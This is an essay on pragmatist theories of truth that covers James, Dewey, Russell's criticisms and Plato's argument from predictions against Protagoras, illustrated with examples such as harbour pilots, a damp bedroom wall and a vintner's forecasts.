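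Anyone who takes the advice to follow their betters therefore needs some way of identifying them. Comparing judgments also helps most when people have formed them independently. If ten pilots learned the channel from the same old chart, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the chart.

The last step assumes that opinions survive comparison because they fit experience. They may also survive because their supporters control appointments or their opponents got tired, and the correct opinion may never have been among those compared. James allows for such failures. He claims only that a future consensus will probably contain more truth than any one person's opinion does now, not that it will be right.

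A relativist will notice that James supports his ranking by reporting that people agree with it. James argues similarly when he defines absolute truth, and he openly acknowledges that the reasoning is circular. He expects experience to separate better opinions from worse ones because it has done so in the past, and if it continues to do so, this expectation will itself have passed the test of experience. The argument gives people a reason to trust some judges more than others and a way to discover later that they chose badly, but it won't help anyone who wants a proof from outside every standpoint.

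### Russell's objections

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell reviewed *Pragmatism* in January 1908 and wrote a longer criticism of the movement in April 1909. He reprinted both in *Philosophical Essays* (1910). In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), he reduced the dispute to whether a belief is judged true by its effects, as pragmatists held, or by its causes, as he held for empirical beliefs.

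Russell took James to mean that a true belief is one that is beneficial to hold. Applying this test requires working out the consequences of holding the belief and of rejecting it, and judging which are better. Russell thought this was often harder than finding out whether the belief is true. Historians can discover by direct investigation that Rousseau's social contract is a myth. To find out whether belief in it did good, they would have to trace its effects through the French Revolution and everything that followed, and their verdict would depend on their politics.

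Russell also distinguished a sign of truth from its meaning. A library's catalogue is a convenient sign of which books the library has. But someone who says that a book is in the library means that it is on the shelves, and would mean this even if the catalogue had no mistakes. Usefulness could be a sign of truth in the same way, and Russell conceded that there are few cases, if any, in which it is clearly useful to believe something false. But he thought pragmatists had argued for usefulness as a sign and then assumed they had shown what truth means.

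To separate the two, Russell imagined that believing in other people would always work even if no one else existed. The belief would also comfort everyone, including misanthropes, who need people to hate. On Russell's reading of James, the belief would be true. Learning this would not make a lonely person less lonely, because he wants other people to actually exist.

Later writers have used more everyday examples. Donaldson mentions a shy man who would do better in a job interview if he believed he was the best candidate, even though he is not. In *James's Children?*, Pihlström recalls that a Finnish school textbook he helped to write illustrated the pragmatist theory with a photograph of Donald Trump and his book *How to Get Rich*. Pupils were asked whether the sentences in Trump's book would be true if they made him rich.

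James had invited such readings by calling the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He had also said that belief in the absolute, the all-embracing mind of idealist philosophy, was true so far as it gave anxious people a "moral holiday". In the preface to *The Meaning of Truth*, he regretted this "unguarded language" and withdrew his claim about the absolute.

James's considered view was that a true belief brings a person into satisfactory relations with the objects it is about, and that the satisfaction has to come from dealing with those objects. In the preface he writes that the existence of the object is, in innumerable cases, "the only reason" why the idea works. The starving man's thought works because there is a house at the end of the path. The shy man's confidence works by steadying his voice, but it does not help him deal with the facts about the other candidates.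 If he relied on it to predict what a fair comparison of the candidates' records would show, his prediction would be wrong.

Pihlström adds that in a central passage James asks what difference it would make if an idea were true, while the crude reading is about the benefits of believing it. James did not always distinguish the two. He also described truth as what is "good in the way of belief", which is hard to read as anything but a remark about believing.

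This reply answers much of Russell's complaint that usefulness is hard to measure. Historians can test a belief about Rousseau's contract by checking whether it leads them to any evidence of such an event and whether it fits what they already know, without adding up the belief's effects on Europe. Russell himself distinguished working in this theoretical sense, where all of a hypothesis's checkable consequences turn out to be true, from usefulness in general. He objected that pragmatists accepted every kind of satisfaction. James counted elegance as a satisfaction, but he always put consistency with earlier truths and new facts ahead of it.

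The reply gives less support to the claim that truth means working. If a belief works because its object is as the belief describes it, Russell can say that this match is the truth and that the working is evidence of it. James objected that critics who say this transfer the word "truth" from the idea to the object, whose existence also explains why false ideas fail. But a match involves both the idea and the object, so Russell need not transfer the word.

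The case of the missing people is harder still for a test of experience. James can say that nobody can have satisfactory relations with people who do not exist, so the belief that they exist would be false. But Russell stipulates that life would go on exactly as if they did exist, so no experience could reveal the mistake. Someone who ranks judges by their records can set this case aside, since it would not change any record. Russell and James could then agree that a good record is a reason for trust but disagree about what it is a record of.

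Russell also had a political worry. He argued that if there is no standard outside the two sides of a dispute, they can only wait to see which of them succeeds, and in the end warships and machine guns will settle questions of truth. He did not accuse James of worshipping force, but he thought the theory led that way. James's ranking partly answers this worry, because people who compare notes about an independent reality can appeal to something outside themselves. Two pilots who disagree about the depth of a channel, for example, can measure it, and the depth does not depend on which of them is stronger.

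### Partial insight and the two rules of belief

James's thought also has a more egalitarian strain alongside the ranking of authorities. In "On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings" (1899), he wrote that no single observer sees the whole of truth or the whole of good, though each gains "a partial superiority of insight from the peculiar position in which he stands".

Position matters partly because it determines what a person can observe. The pilot knows where the sandbank is, but the ship's cook may be the only one aboard who knows that the helmsman has not slept. Position also affects which facts people attend to and how they group them. In *Pragmatism*, James points out that Waterloo counts as a victory for an Englishman and a defeat for a Frenchman, although its details are the same for both. People cannot choose their sensations, but they choose which to emphasise. James compares this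 to carving a statue from marble they did not make.

Everyone can have some superior insight and still have reason to follow their betters if authority is limited to particular kinds of question, as earned authority is. This gives a partial ranking, which puts some judges above others on a given question and leaves other pairs unordered. For example, it might leave the pilot and the cook unordered on whether the ship should sail tonight, since each knows something relevant that the other does not.

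People also differ in how readily they believe. In "The Will to Believe" (1896), James set out two rules, to believe truth and to avoid error. The rules can conflict, since someone who believed nothing would avoid every error but miss every truth. A person gathering mushrooms for dinner should leave the doubtful ones in the ground. A botanist searching the same wood for a rare species may take them home, because a few wasted specimens matter less to her than missing the one she came for. The two may be equally good judges of mushrooms and have the same evidence, but they weigh the two kinds of mistake differently because they have different purposes. The same may be true of people who assess AI outputs.

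James used the distinction to defend a right to believe ahead of the evidence. He limited this right to important choices that the evidence cannot settle and where waiting amounts to choosing one side, and he was thinking especially of religious belief. According to James, the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart took him to be arguing that all good desires must be fulfilled, so people should believe whatever they have a good desire to believe. James replied that no real believer ever reasoned like that. Having a right to believe something also doesn't make it true. A person who believes early may later find that she was wrong, and James's test applies to her belief like any other.

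### Many truths and one ideal

James speaks of the absolute truth as a single set of formulations towards which all opinions may converge, but he also ridicules "THE Truth" as an idol of the rationalistic mind and calls it a mark of youth to think that one system must be right and every other wrong. Donaldson concludes that James vacillated between assuming that there is one best way to organise experience and suggesting that there may be several, each consistent in itself but impossible to combine with the rest. For example, ripe bananas might be yellow in the best version of common sense and have no colour in the best version of physics. Donaldson finds no argument in James that rules this out.

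Some of James's pluralism is easy to combine with convergence. If each observer notices something that the others miss, they have more reason to compare notes, and a final opinion would draw on what each of them noticed. English and French historians can agree about everything that happened at Waterloo and still feel differently about it. The botanist and the person gathering mushrooms disagree about what to do with a doubtful specimen, but they can agree about what it is once one of them has looked at the spores.

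James cannot hold both that opinions will converge and that conflicting systems might all be final. If common sense and physics contradict each other about colour, and no further experience would remove the contradiction, opinions about colour will not converge. He could say that the two systems answer different questions, but then they would not conflict. Even without a contradiction, two theories might fit all the evidence equally well, and people might never agree on which to prefer because they care about different kinds of simplicity.

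James could give up the single ideal without much damage to his ranking of judges. To admit that he may be wrong about the sandbank, a pilot needs only the idea of a better opinion about it, and doesn't have to suppose that opinions on every subject will one day form a single system. He also has good reason to expect pilots to agree in time, because ships run aground where the sand is, whatever their crews believe, but he has no comparable reason to expect that the fishermen, the shipping company and the people who swim there will ever agree on what the harbour is for.

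## Dewey on problems, inquiry and warranted judgement

James ranked judges by their experience, but he said little about how a later experience shows that an earlier one was mistaken. John Dewey worked on that question for more than thirty years. He started from the claim that things are what people experience them as, which seems to rule out mistakes.

### Equally real, unequally true

Dewey set out this claim in a 1905 essay, *The Postulate of Immediate Empiricism*, using the example of a horse. A horse-trader, a jockey, a zoologist and a timid family man who wants a safe animal for his carriage would give different accounts of it. Dewey saw no reason to call one account real and the others mere appearance. Each account also shows whose it is, which helps other people understand why it differs. The trader and the zoologist may both look at the teeth, but the trader does so to estimate the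 horse's age and price, and the zoologist to work out how the species is related to others.

Dewey treats the metaphysician's horse in the same way, so no account has metaphysical privilege, not even that of an imaginary being that knows everything. For Dewey, knowing is only one way of experiencing things, along with enjoying, fearing and using them. Philosophers therefore have no right to assume that a thing is really just what a perfect knower would find it to be.

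A cognitive relativist could accept all of this. But Dewey does not conclude that every account is equally true, and he uses an example to explain why. A noise startles him, and as he experiences it, it is fearsome. Then he finds that it is the wind tapping a shade against the window. He writes that the content of the later experience is "doubtless truer" but "in no sense more real".

Dewey uses "real" to mean only that something exists or happens. He thinks philosophers confuse this with a second use of the word, which praises something as genuine. A person's fright can really happen and still be a poor guide to whether he is in danger. In the same way, a buyer's impression that a horse is sound and a vet's impression that it is lame are equally real experiences. If the horse starts limping on the way home, the buyer learns to trust the vet's impression about legs. The vet can correct the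 buyer without being given a privileged standpoint in advance.

Dewey imagines a critic who objects that Dewey knew all along he was frightened, so the whole episode was knowledge, imperfect at first and better later. He answers that being frightened differs from knowing that one is frightened, and that a person can simply be frightened. The fright leads to knowledge because it makes him investigate. Afterwards he can describe the noise as coming from wind and a shade, and the fright as a useless reaction to a sudden sound. He adds that people can often call one experience truer than another only when they look back.

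The essay also invites a more serious objection. Dewey says that the thing experienced has changed, but if the fearsome noise and the harmless noise are different things, it is hard to see how discovering one could correct a mistake about the other. In a note he added when he reprinted the essay, Dewey replied that different things can still be continuous, as a seed is with the flower that grows from it. He also denied that his view makes things begin to exist when people experience them. We experience most things as having been there already, and someone who finds the shade finds something that was tapping before she got up to look.

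### How a mistake leads to its own correction

Dewey's test case is the Zöllner illusion, a drawing of parallel lines crossed by short slanting strokes that make the lines seem to lean towards each other. If things are what people experience them as, the lines converge. But everyone who measures them says they are parallel.

Dewey accepts that the lines in the viewer's experience converge. He says the question of truth is what that experience is worth. He thinks people can answer it only by taking the experience seriously, because it contains "all the grounds and clues" for its own correction.

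He does not describe the correction step by step, but it could go like this. The viewer sees the gap between two lines narrowing towards the top, so she measures it with a ruler and finds the same width at both ends. She then covers the slanting strokes with strips of paper, and the lines stop leaning, which gives her some idea of what caused the mistake. She never compares her experience with the lines as they are apart from all experience, so she can accept the relativist's argument that nobody could make that comparison and still find out that she was wrong.

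Burke, in *What is a Situation?*, compares Dewey's starting point with that of Descartes, who looked for something he could not doubt. On Burke's reading, Dewey found that the distinction between appearance and reality does not apply to the occurrence of an appearance. If two lines look convergent to a viewer, she may be wrong about the lines, but not about the fact that they look convergent to her. Dewey wanted only somewhere to begin, whereas Descartes wanted a foundation for a permanent system of knowledge.

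Dewey overstated how much the mistaken experience contains. The drawing did not include a ruler, so a viewer with no reason to measure the lines could stay mistaken for life. A stubborn viewer who did measure them could insist that the ruler bends. We trust the ruler because its results agree with what happens when people fold the paper, cut along the lines or use another ruler, so its authority is earned. The impression that the lines lean agrees with none of these. Even after measuring, the viewer will probably still see the lines lean, but she will no longer rely on that impression when she cuts the paper.

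The requirement that one experience lead to another also limits what a perfect knower could contribute. Dewey describes someone who wakes in a pitch-dark room with a vague impression of a table. An all-knowing being would by definition have a truer view of the room. But Dewey says this view could be the truth of the person's impression only if a continuous series of experiences, such as reaching out and touching the table, could lead from the impression to the view.

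### The pattern of inquiry

In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), Dewey turned these ideas into a general theory. He used "logic" to mean the study of inquiry, including how people control it to reach assertions they are entitled to make.

Dewey begins with living things. An animal lives in balance with its surroundings until something upsets that balance, such as a shortage of food, and then it searches until it has restored the balance. Dewey thinks human inquiry developed out of this pattern. He therefore defines doubt as a disturbed relation between a living thing and its surroundings, not as a private state of mind.

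Dewey contrasts this with the view he finds in Aristotle, that inquiry only gives us a better look at something already there, like travelling to a museum to see the exhibits. He holds that people cannot inquire without changing something, even if they only turn their heads or press a surface to see whether it gives. Scientific experiments make such changes deliberately.

A course outline from the University of Houston goes through the stages that Dewey distinguishes in the book's chapter on the pattern of inquiry. With the test and the result listed separately, they are as follows:

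1. **An unsettled situation:** people do not know how to respond, and they have not yet worked out what to ask.
2. **A problem:** they state what needs an answer, which already affects where they will look.
3. **A hypothesis:** the settled facts of the case suggest a possible solution.
4. **Reasoning:** they work out what else should be so if the hypothesis is right.
5. **A test by action:** they do something that should turn out one way if the hypothesis is right and another way if it is wrong.
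6. **A settled situation:** they know how to go on, and they can assert the answer.

Suppose a tenant notices a musty smell in her bedroom and a dark patch on the outside wall. She does not know whether to paint over the patch, ring the landlord or move the bed. Dewey would say that the situation itself is doubtful, not just her state of mind, because the trouble lies in the interaction between her and the room.

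She then asks where the water is coming from. This is progress, but the question could also mislead her. If she had asked which paint covers stains best, she would have gone to a shop and learned nothing about where the water was coming from.

To find a hypothesis, the tenant looks for what is already definite. Dewey's example of this stage is a fire in a crowded hall. People there do not know whether they will get out, but they know a good deal about how fires spread and how crowds behave, and can base a plan on it. The tenant knows that the patch is behind a wardrobe, that she keeps the window shut, and that the gutter above is old. These facts suggest two explanations. Rain may be leaking in from the gutter, or moisture from the room's air may be condensing on the cold wall.

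Next she works out what each explanation implies. If the gutter leaks, water is coming through the wall from outside. If the cause is condensation, the water is coming from the room. To find out which, she dries the patch with a hairdryer, tapes kitchen foil over it and seals the edges. After two days there are droplets on the room side of the foil, and the plaster behind it is dry. She moves the wardrobe away from the wall and opens the window every morning, and over the next month the patch does not return.

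Until the test, she has to treat the facts as provisional too. The old gutter looked like evidence, but it turned out to be unrelated to the patch. Dewey thought scientists had only recently learned to treat both their facts and their theories as provisional, and that people had hardly begun to do so in religion, politics and morals.

Dewey says that everyday and scientific inquiry follow the same pattern but deal with different subject matter. The tenant is interested in qualities such as the smell and the stain, because she has to live with them. A physicist studying the same wall would look for a relation between its temperature and the amount of water vapour in the air, which would hold for any wall.

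Dewey thinks no solution is final, because each one creates new conditions in which something else can go wrong. Opening the window, for example, makes the bedroom cold, so the tenant now has a heating problem. He warns that philosophers who claim to have found a final and comprehensive solution have stopped inquiring and taken up "apologetics or propaganda".

This gives Dewey a reason for fallibilism beyond the usual one, the weakness of human minds. Even a very good inquirer has to use habits and ideas formed in the past to deal with a future that will not simply repeat it. The tenant's conclusion may serve her well all winter and mislead her in spring if the gutter does crack. A judge's record can mislead in the same way, as the harbour pilot's can after a storm has moved the sand.

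### What makes an assertion warranted

Dewey would call the tenant's conclusion warrantedly assertible, because her inquiry resolved the problem that prompted it. The reference entry *Warranted Assertibility* explains the idea in terms of grounds and consequences. An assertion needs adequate evidence and must give reliable guidance, both judged relative to the circumstances. The tenant's grounds are the droplets on the foil, and the consequence is that the wall stays dry when she airs the room. A neighbour who blamed condensation without looking at the wall would have been right but would have had no warrant for the assertion.

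Dewey's view of how warrant relates to truth is less clear. In his 1941 reply to Bertrand Russell, "Propositions, Warranted Assertibility, and Truth", he offered warranted assertibility as a definition of knowledge in the honorific sense, in which only true beliefs count as knowledge. But he also approved of Peirce's account of truth as investigators' final opinion, and later investigators may reject a conclusion that is warranted today. The most consistent reading is that warrant, like James's temporary truth, is the standing a judgement has now, while truth is the standing it would keep under any further inquiry, though Dewey did not always distinguish the two.

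In the same article, Dewey kept the traditional idea that a true judgement corresponds to something, but he gave the word a practical meaning. A judgement corresponds as a key answers to a lock, or as a solution meets the requirements of a problem. The key need not resemble the lock. More than one key may open it, but most will not, and wanting a key to work does not make it work. A realist will add that a key turns because its shape fits the parts inside, and that this fit is what philosophers meant by correspondence. Dewey can agree about the fit, but he would still say that people learn about it by trying keys.

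Dewey differs from James in holding that an idea must satisfy the conditions set by the problem. James wrote of the believer's satisfaction, which critics took to mean a pleasant feeling, and some readers attributed the same view to Dewey. In a passage reprinted in his *Essays in Experimental Logic* (1916), Dewey denied having identified truth with any satisfaction except the kind that arises when people apply an idea to existing things and it does what they intended.

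The tenant might have preferred to find a leaking gutter, because the landlord would have had to pay for it. Her disappointment does not count against the conclusion, since she has her answer from the foil and the dry wall. The difference between pleasing someone and resolving a situation also affects how we rank judges. A decorator who seals damp patches with thick paint may keep customers happy for months, but he has not resolved the situation if the damp comes back through the paint. On Dewey's test, we should look at the walls a year later before we recommend him.

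### Revising the purpose of an inquiry

The tenant could judge her solution only because she knew what she wanted from it. If purposes were simply given, inquiry could rank ways of achieving them but could not judge whether they were worth having. Dewey wanted inquiry to judge purposes too. According to *Nagel's Lectures on Dewey's Logic*, a report on the philosopher Ernest Nagel's teaching, Dewey wrote the *Logic* to help the social sciences progress as quickly as the natural sciences, and what he saw as chaos in moral and social thought motivated his interest in logic.

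Dewey dealt with purposes more fully in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). When something is wrong or missing, people form what he calls an end-in-view, a result they plan to bring about. It guides their actions as a hypothesis guides an experiment, and they can find out that the end was a bad one.

Dewey illustrates this with a comic tale by the English essayist Charles Lamb. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners burn their fingers on the roasted meat, lick them and like the taste. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they shut pigs in a house and set fire to it. Dewey points out that this practice would not be absurd if people could judge the value of an end without considering the means. The pork tastes as good as ever, but nobody who considers the loss of the houses would still want pork obtained this way.

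The tenant's purposes changed less dramatically. At first she wanted a clean-looking wall before her parents came to stay. Once she learned that the water came from the air in the room, she realized fresh paint would soon be stained again and decided she wanted a dry room instead. She might revise that aim too if keeping the room dry meant sleeping in the cold.

One objection is that she did not revise her ends, but only found a better way to achieve a deeper one, such as comfort. Dewey can accept this description of her case but deny that a fixed end must always underlie people's other ends. He observes that physicians learn what health is largely by finding out what is wrong with their patients, rather than starting with an idea of perfect health and working backwards. People can examine any of their purposes in this way, provided they leave others in place while they do it.

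Dewey's argument has the same limit as the relativist's criticism of custom. The story about the pigs persuades us because we already value houses. Dewey can show a person that her ends conflict with each other, or require her to give up more than she thought, but he has to start from something she already cares about. People who begin with different ends may therefore revise them carefully and still disagree about what counts as success.

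### Perspectives as relations in nature

In Dewey's example, the horse is too slow for the jockey and pleasantly gentle for the family man. Several philosophers in the 1920s argued that such qualities are relations in nature and do not exist only in the men's minds. George Herbert Mead, Dewey's former colleague at Chicago, defended this view in a 1926 address, "The Objective Reality of Perspectives". He drew on the English philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who was responding to Einstein's physics. In 1927 the American philosopher Arthur Murphy called the view "objective relativism" and attributed it to both Dewey and Whitehead.

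Grass is food for a cow but not for a human being, because cows can digest it and people cannot. Being food is therefore relative to an animal, but it does not depend on anyone's opinion or point of view. Dewey makes a similar point in the *Logic*. A natural world exists independently of any living thing, but it is a creature's environment only so far as it plays a part in that creature's life.

An objective relativist holds that many properties are relative to something but, unlike a cognitive relativist, does not hold that the truth of statements about them is relative. The statement "grass is food for cows" describes a relation, but it is as true for a human being as it would be for a cow.

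The American philosopher Arthur Lovejoy attacked objective relativism in *The Revolt Against Dualism* (1930), arguing in part that it leaves no room for error. If the Zöllner lines really converge relative to the viewer and really are parallel relative to the ruler, nobody seems to have made a mistake. He also thought the theory had mostly given a new label to qualities that depend on a perceiver, which philosophers had always called subjective.

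Dewey's distinction between reality and truth helps with the complaint about error. The viewer makes no error in saying that the lines look convergent from where she sits, but she does if she expects a ruler to show the gap narrowing. Mead's later essay *A Pragmatic Theory of Truth* makes the related point that truth concerns the world only so far as the world is involved in a problem. On this view, the viewer can be wrong about the lines only once she asks something about them or relies on them.

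A cognitive relativist may not like this reply, because to explain the viewer's error we have to say both that the lines look convergent from her seat and that a ruler will show equal gaps. We do not offer that statement as true only from her perspective, or only from that of someone using the ruler. Objective relativists can place many properties in perspectives, but they seem to need some truths about how the perspectives are related, which they expect anyone who checks to find.

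### Russell's cards and Caesar's river

Russell admired Dewey and agreed with most of his opinions, but not with his treatment of truth. In his history of Western philosophy, Russell (1945) quotes the definition of inquiry from Dewey's *Logic* as the "controlled or directed transformation of an indeterminate situation" into one so determinate that it forms a unified whole. He objects that this also describes a drill-sergeant with a crowd of recruits or a bricklayer with a heap of bricks, who turn disorder into order without finding anything out.

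He also imagines that someone hands him a disordered pack of cards and asks what sequence they are in. A follower of Dewey, he says, would first arrange the cards and then report the new sequence as the result of his inquiry. If people complained that they had wanted to know the original order, the follower would tell them their ideas were too static.

The joke works because Dewey does say that every inquiry changes something. But an inquirer may make only those changes that help to answer the question. Someone who wants to know the order of the cards can turn them over one at a time and record each, but sorting them first would destroy the evidence. The tenant could dry the wall and tape foil to it, but if she had replaced the plaster on the first day, she might never have found out where the water came from. The drill-sergeant solves a problem without reaching a judgement, whereas Dewey's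 inquiries end in something a person can assert.

Russell thinks that any such repair brings truth back in. We used to say that inquiry differs from bricklaying because it aims to find out some truth, but Dewey cannot say this if he defines truth in terms of inquiry. Dewey can answer that the problem provides the purpose, which is enough to exclude sorting the cards. But the problem here is to say what order the cards were in, and Russell could fairly reply that an answer that does this is what he calls true.

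Russell presses the point with questions about the past. He says that a follower of Dewey, asked whether he had coffee at breakfast, would have to believe first that he did and then that he did not, and see which belief had the more satisfactory effects. This repeats the mistake that critics made about James. To test the hypothesis, a person would look for a used cup or wet grounds in the pot, and the pleasure of believing in the coffee would be irrelevant. Russell's example of a general who receives reports about enemy movements has the same weakness. He says that Dewey would have to wait for the battle and call the reports satisfactory if the general won. But the scouts were asked where the enemy was, and another scout could check that before the battle.

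A more troubling way to settle a situation is to remove the doubter. Dewey defines doubt as a disturbed relation between a living thing and its surroundings, so removing the living thing ends the relation. His 1941 reply to an earlier version of Russell's criticism also applies here. He complains that Russell turns a doubtful situation into a personal doubt, and then into a private discomfort, so that anything that relieves the discomfort will pass for truth. If the tenant moves out, she no longer worries about the wall, but the next tenant will smell the same damp. Her inquiry has stopped without reaching an answer, and nobody has gained a warrant to say anything about the wall.

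This works as long as somebody is left to take up the question. Russell gives an example in which nobody is left, though he uses it to show the limits of his own suggestion that false beliefs lead to surprise. If the sun exploded and killed everyone at once, nobody would be surprised, but everyone who had expected to live until the next day would have been wrong. Dewey can say that no inquiry would ever resolve the matter, but Russell would insist that these people were still mistaken.

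Dewey has more trouble with changes to the facts when they affect the evidence. Russell asks whether Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the river where he began a civil war in 49 BC. He says someone who disliked the usual answer could, with enough skill and power, arrange a society in which the opposite answer had warranted assertibility. Dewey can reply that making people content with a denial does not answer a historian's question, since the historian still has to explain the surviving accounts of the war. But suppose this person burns those accounts and has experts forge others. Honest historians might then follow the evidence carefully and conclude that Caesar never crossed.

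Dewey could say that the historians' conclusion is warranted but false. Most philosophers would agree, since forged evidence can mislead anyone. But he can say this only if truth is more than present warrant, and Peirce's final opinion cannot provide that further standard if the evidence is lost for good. James faced the same difficulty with events that left no trace, though here someone removed the traces deliberately.

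Russell called Dewey's philosophy a "power philosophy", and he feared that people would lose their humility if they stopped thinking of truth as largely outside their control. Dewey's insistence that a problem sets its own conditions partly answers this fear, but it protects inquirers only while the person whose judgement is being tested cannot control those conditions. For example, a surveyor who certifies that walls are dry, and is the only person allowed to measure them afterwards, can have a perfect record even if the walls are damp.

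## Whether a judgement can be better without being truer

James and Dewey ranked judgements by how they work out in experience, and were willing to call the better ones truer. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (Harold Fowler's translation, 1921), Protagoras tries to rank judgements by success without calling any truer. He holds that things are for each person as they seem to that person, so he cannot say that wise people have more true beliefs than fools.

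### The sick man's food

Protagoras needed some account of wisdom because he charged high fees for teaching it. Socrates asks why, if every perception is true, Protagoras did not make a pig or a baboon the measure of all things, and why anyone should pay a teacher who is no wiser than a tadpole. Protagoras is dead by the time of this conversation, so Socrates makes up a reply for him.

Food that tastes pleasant to a healthy man can taste bitter to a sick one. According to Protagoras, the sick man is not mistaken, because the food really is bitter for him. The physician uses drugs to bring him into a better condition, in which food tastes good. Teachers do the same for the soul with words, farmers do it for sickly plants, and good speakers make beneficial things seem just to a city. Protagoras calls the new appearances "better than the others, but in no wise truer", though inexperienced people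 call them true.

Keeling (2020) explains in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions* that this reply separates wisdom from knowledge. On this view, everyone has equal knowledge, because all beliefs are true, but only a few people can improve the condition of others. Rorty had a similar reason for preferring the sun-centred description of the solar system.

Protagoras still has to say who decides that the new condition is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* points out that people disagree about which beliefs are beneficial, and if all beliefs are true, then all of these conflicting beliefs are true too. Protagoras could answer that each patient decides whether the treatment has helped. Keeling thinks the speech leaves this open, although the example of the speaker and the city suggests that some benefits do not depend on what people think of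 them.

### The argument from predictions

Before Plato turns to predictions, Socrates narrows the doctrine, partly in response to the self-refutation argument. In the narrower version, each person is still the measure of what is hot, dry or sweet for them, and each city of what is just or pious for it. But not everyone knows what will cure them, and nobody would dare to claim that a policy will benefit a city just because the city thinks so. Keeling argues that Plato's next target is the claim that people are always right about how things seem to them, including how things will seem in the future.

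The argument goes like this:

1. If people are the measure of how things seem to them, they are also the measure of how things will seem to them later.
2. There are experts, whose skill consists in improving how things seem to other people.
3. To do this, experts must be able to predict how things will seem to other people, often better than those people can.
4. Sometimes an expert and a layperson make opposite predictions about what the layperson will experience.
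5. If the expert turns out to be right, the layperson had a false belief about their own future experience.

It follows that either people are not always the measure of their own future experience or there are no experts. Protagoras cannot accept that there are no experts, because he claims to be one.

Plato supports the third and fourth steps with examples. A man expects to get a fever, and a physician disagrees. Socrates asks whether the man might become feverish for himself but not for the physician, and the mathematician Theodorus says that would be ridiculous. A wine-grower can judge better than a lyre-player whether a wine will be sweet, and a cook can judge better than an untrained guest how much the guest will enjoy a banquet. A musician can judge better than a gymnastics teacher whether music that nobody has played yet will sound tuneful, even to that teacher. Plato's last example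 is Protagoras, who boasted that he could predict better than anyone which arguments would persuade a court.

These experts can make mistakes. Keeling's imaginary vintner does not have to be right about every wine and drinker, and a cook who is right about dinner has no special authority on politics. Their authority is earned, which is not enough for Plato, who thinks wisdom must be a kind of knowledge. As Keeling notices, Plato credits the experts in this passage only with better opinions, but that would be enough for a fallibilist.

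The gymnastics teacher is the most useful example for comparing standpoints. He and the musician have different training and listen for different things. Plato asks which of them can better predict what the gymnastics teacher will hear. The teacher can settle this by listening, without accepting the musician's theory of harmony. A relativist would object that we have no neutral way to decide which of them hears the music as it really is, but Plato's question doesn't require us to decide that.

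The decisive premise, that the music sounded tuneful, comes from the person who predicted that it would not, so the relativist's charge of circularity does not apply here. The musician has therefore shown she is a better judge of this question without appealing to her own standards or to a standpoint above them both.

### What Keeling thinks the argument refutes

According to Keeling, scholars have paid less attention to this argument than to the self-refutation argument, although David Sedley, a historian of ancient philosophy, called this one the "decisive knockout blow against Protagoras". Keeling agrees that it succeeds against Protagoras, since it shows that he cannot believe both that some people are experts and that everyone is infallible about their own perceptions. But Keeling does not regard it as a final refutation of relativism.

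A follower who had no fees to justify could deny that experts judge better than other people. He would then have to say that physicians are no better than their patients at predicting fevers. This position is consistent but hard to live by, since many ordinary skills depend on prediction. Keeling gives the example of engineers, who must be able to tell whether a bridge will bear the weight of cars.

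The argument also does not apply to people who make no prediction, since someone who has no idea how a wine will taste cannot turn out to be wrong about it. It does not apply to present feelings either. Socrates admits that it is harder, and perhaps impossible, to prove people wrong about what they currently feel.

Modern cognitive relativists can accept Plato's conclusion more easily than Protagoras could, because they already allow that people can be wrong by the standards of their own scheme. But they also have to accept that an outsider may be better than insiders at predicting what the insiders will experience.

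Suppose villagers expect a ceremony to bring rain before the new moon, and a meteorologist expects dry weather. If the ground is still dry at the new moon, the villagers can see that for themselves. They may decide that somebody performed the ceremony badly and go on believing in it. Even so, the meteorologist made the better prediction of what they would see.

### Three relativist replies

Protagoras could reply that each forecast was true for the person who made it. Keeling tests this reply with the vintner. A customer predicts that a wine will taste dry to him tomorrow, and the vintner predicts that it will taste sweet to him. If the customer's prediction is true for him, the wine will taste dry to him, and the vintner will not have improved anything. If her belief somehow makes it taste sweet to him, his prediction was false for him. If she persuades him overnight that it will taste sweet,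 his new prediction will come true, but his original one will still have been false.

The reply therefore works only if Protagoras gives up the claim that experts judge better than other people. It also makes "true for him" harder to distinguish from "he believes it", since nothing the customer tastes tomorrow could count against his prediction.

A second reply is that later experience has no authority over earlier judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Protagoras might say that the wine seemed to one self as if it would be dry and seems sweet to a later self, so no prediction is ever proved wrong. This reply fits the doctrine of flux, which Plato discusses alongside Protagoras's view and which holds that a perceiver does not remain the same person from one perception to the next.

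Keeling answers that if the customer does not survive until tomorrow, the vintner cannot predict what he will taste, so this reply rules out experts too. A more practical answer is that a customer who asks today which wine to order for tomorrow's dinner wants to know how it will taste tomorrow. He has already accepted that tomorrow's experience will determine whether the advice was good.

Still, the reply is right about judgements that do not predict the later experience. A man might love a song at twenty and find it sentimental at forty. His later reaction does not show that he was wrong unless he had predicted that he would always love it. He may have become harder to please. Likewise, if he has a cold tomorrow and the wine tastes of nothing, that refutes "I will enjoy this wine tomorrow" but not "this is a good wine". A later experience can correct a judgement if the judgement gave someone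 reason to expect something else, but not merely because the experience came later.

The third reply is that laypeople may later agree with an expert because the expert has changed their taste instead of meeting it. A cook finds out what a guest likes and prepares it, but Protagoras's physician changes how food tastes to the patient. Similarly, a speaker in court predicts that the jurors will find his argument persuasive and then tries to persuade them.

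A layperson's prediction can still be wrong in such cases. A juror who expected to remain unconvinced was wrong if the speech convinced him, however it did so. The expert may also still have predicted well. A physician who says that food will taste pleasant after a course of drugs is predicting the drugs' effect, which others can check by comparing patients who took them with patients who did not.

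But the reply does weaken the value of the layperson's approval. If a drug made people content with whatever happened to them, a physician who prescribed it could correctly predict that every patient would report feeling better. Her perfect record of predictions would not show that she had done her patients any good.

Education is a less dramatic example of the same problem. After three years of lessons, a pupil who used to like pop songs prefers fugues and is grateful to his teacher. Another teacher might have given him a love of jazz and earned the same gratitude. Each teacher could have correctly predicted that he would be grateful, but we could not tell from his gratitude which taste was better.

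The sick man's case is easier because, before the physician arrived, he already wanted to enjoy his food. The drugs changed his sense of taste but not what he wanted from the treatment. We can therefore ask whether a result meets a standard that the judge already held. This test will not settle every case, since people are sometimes glad to have acquired new standards, as the music pupil was.

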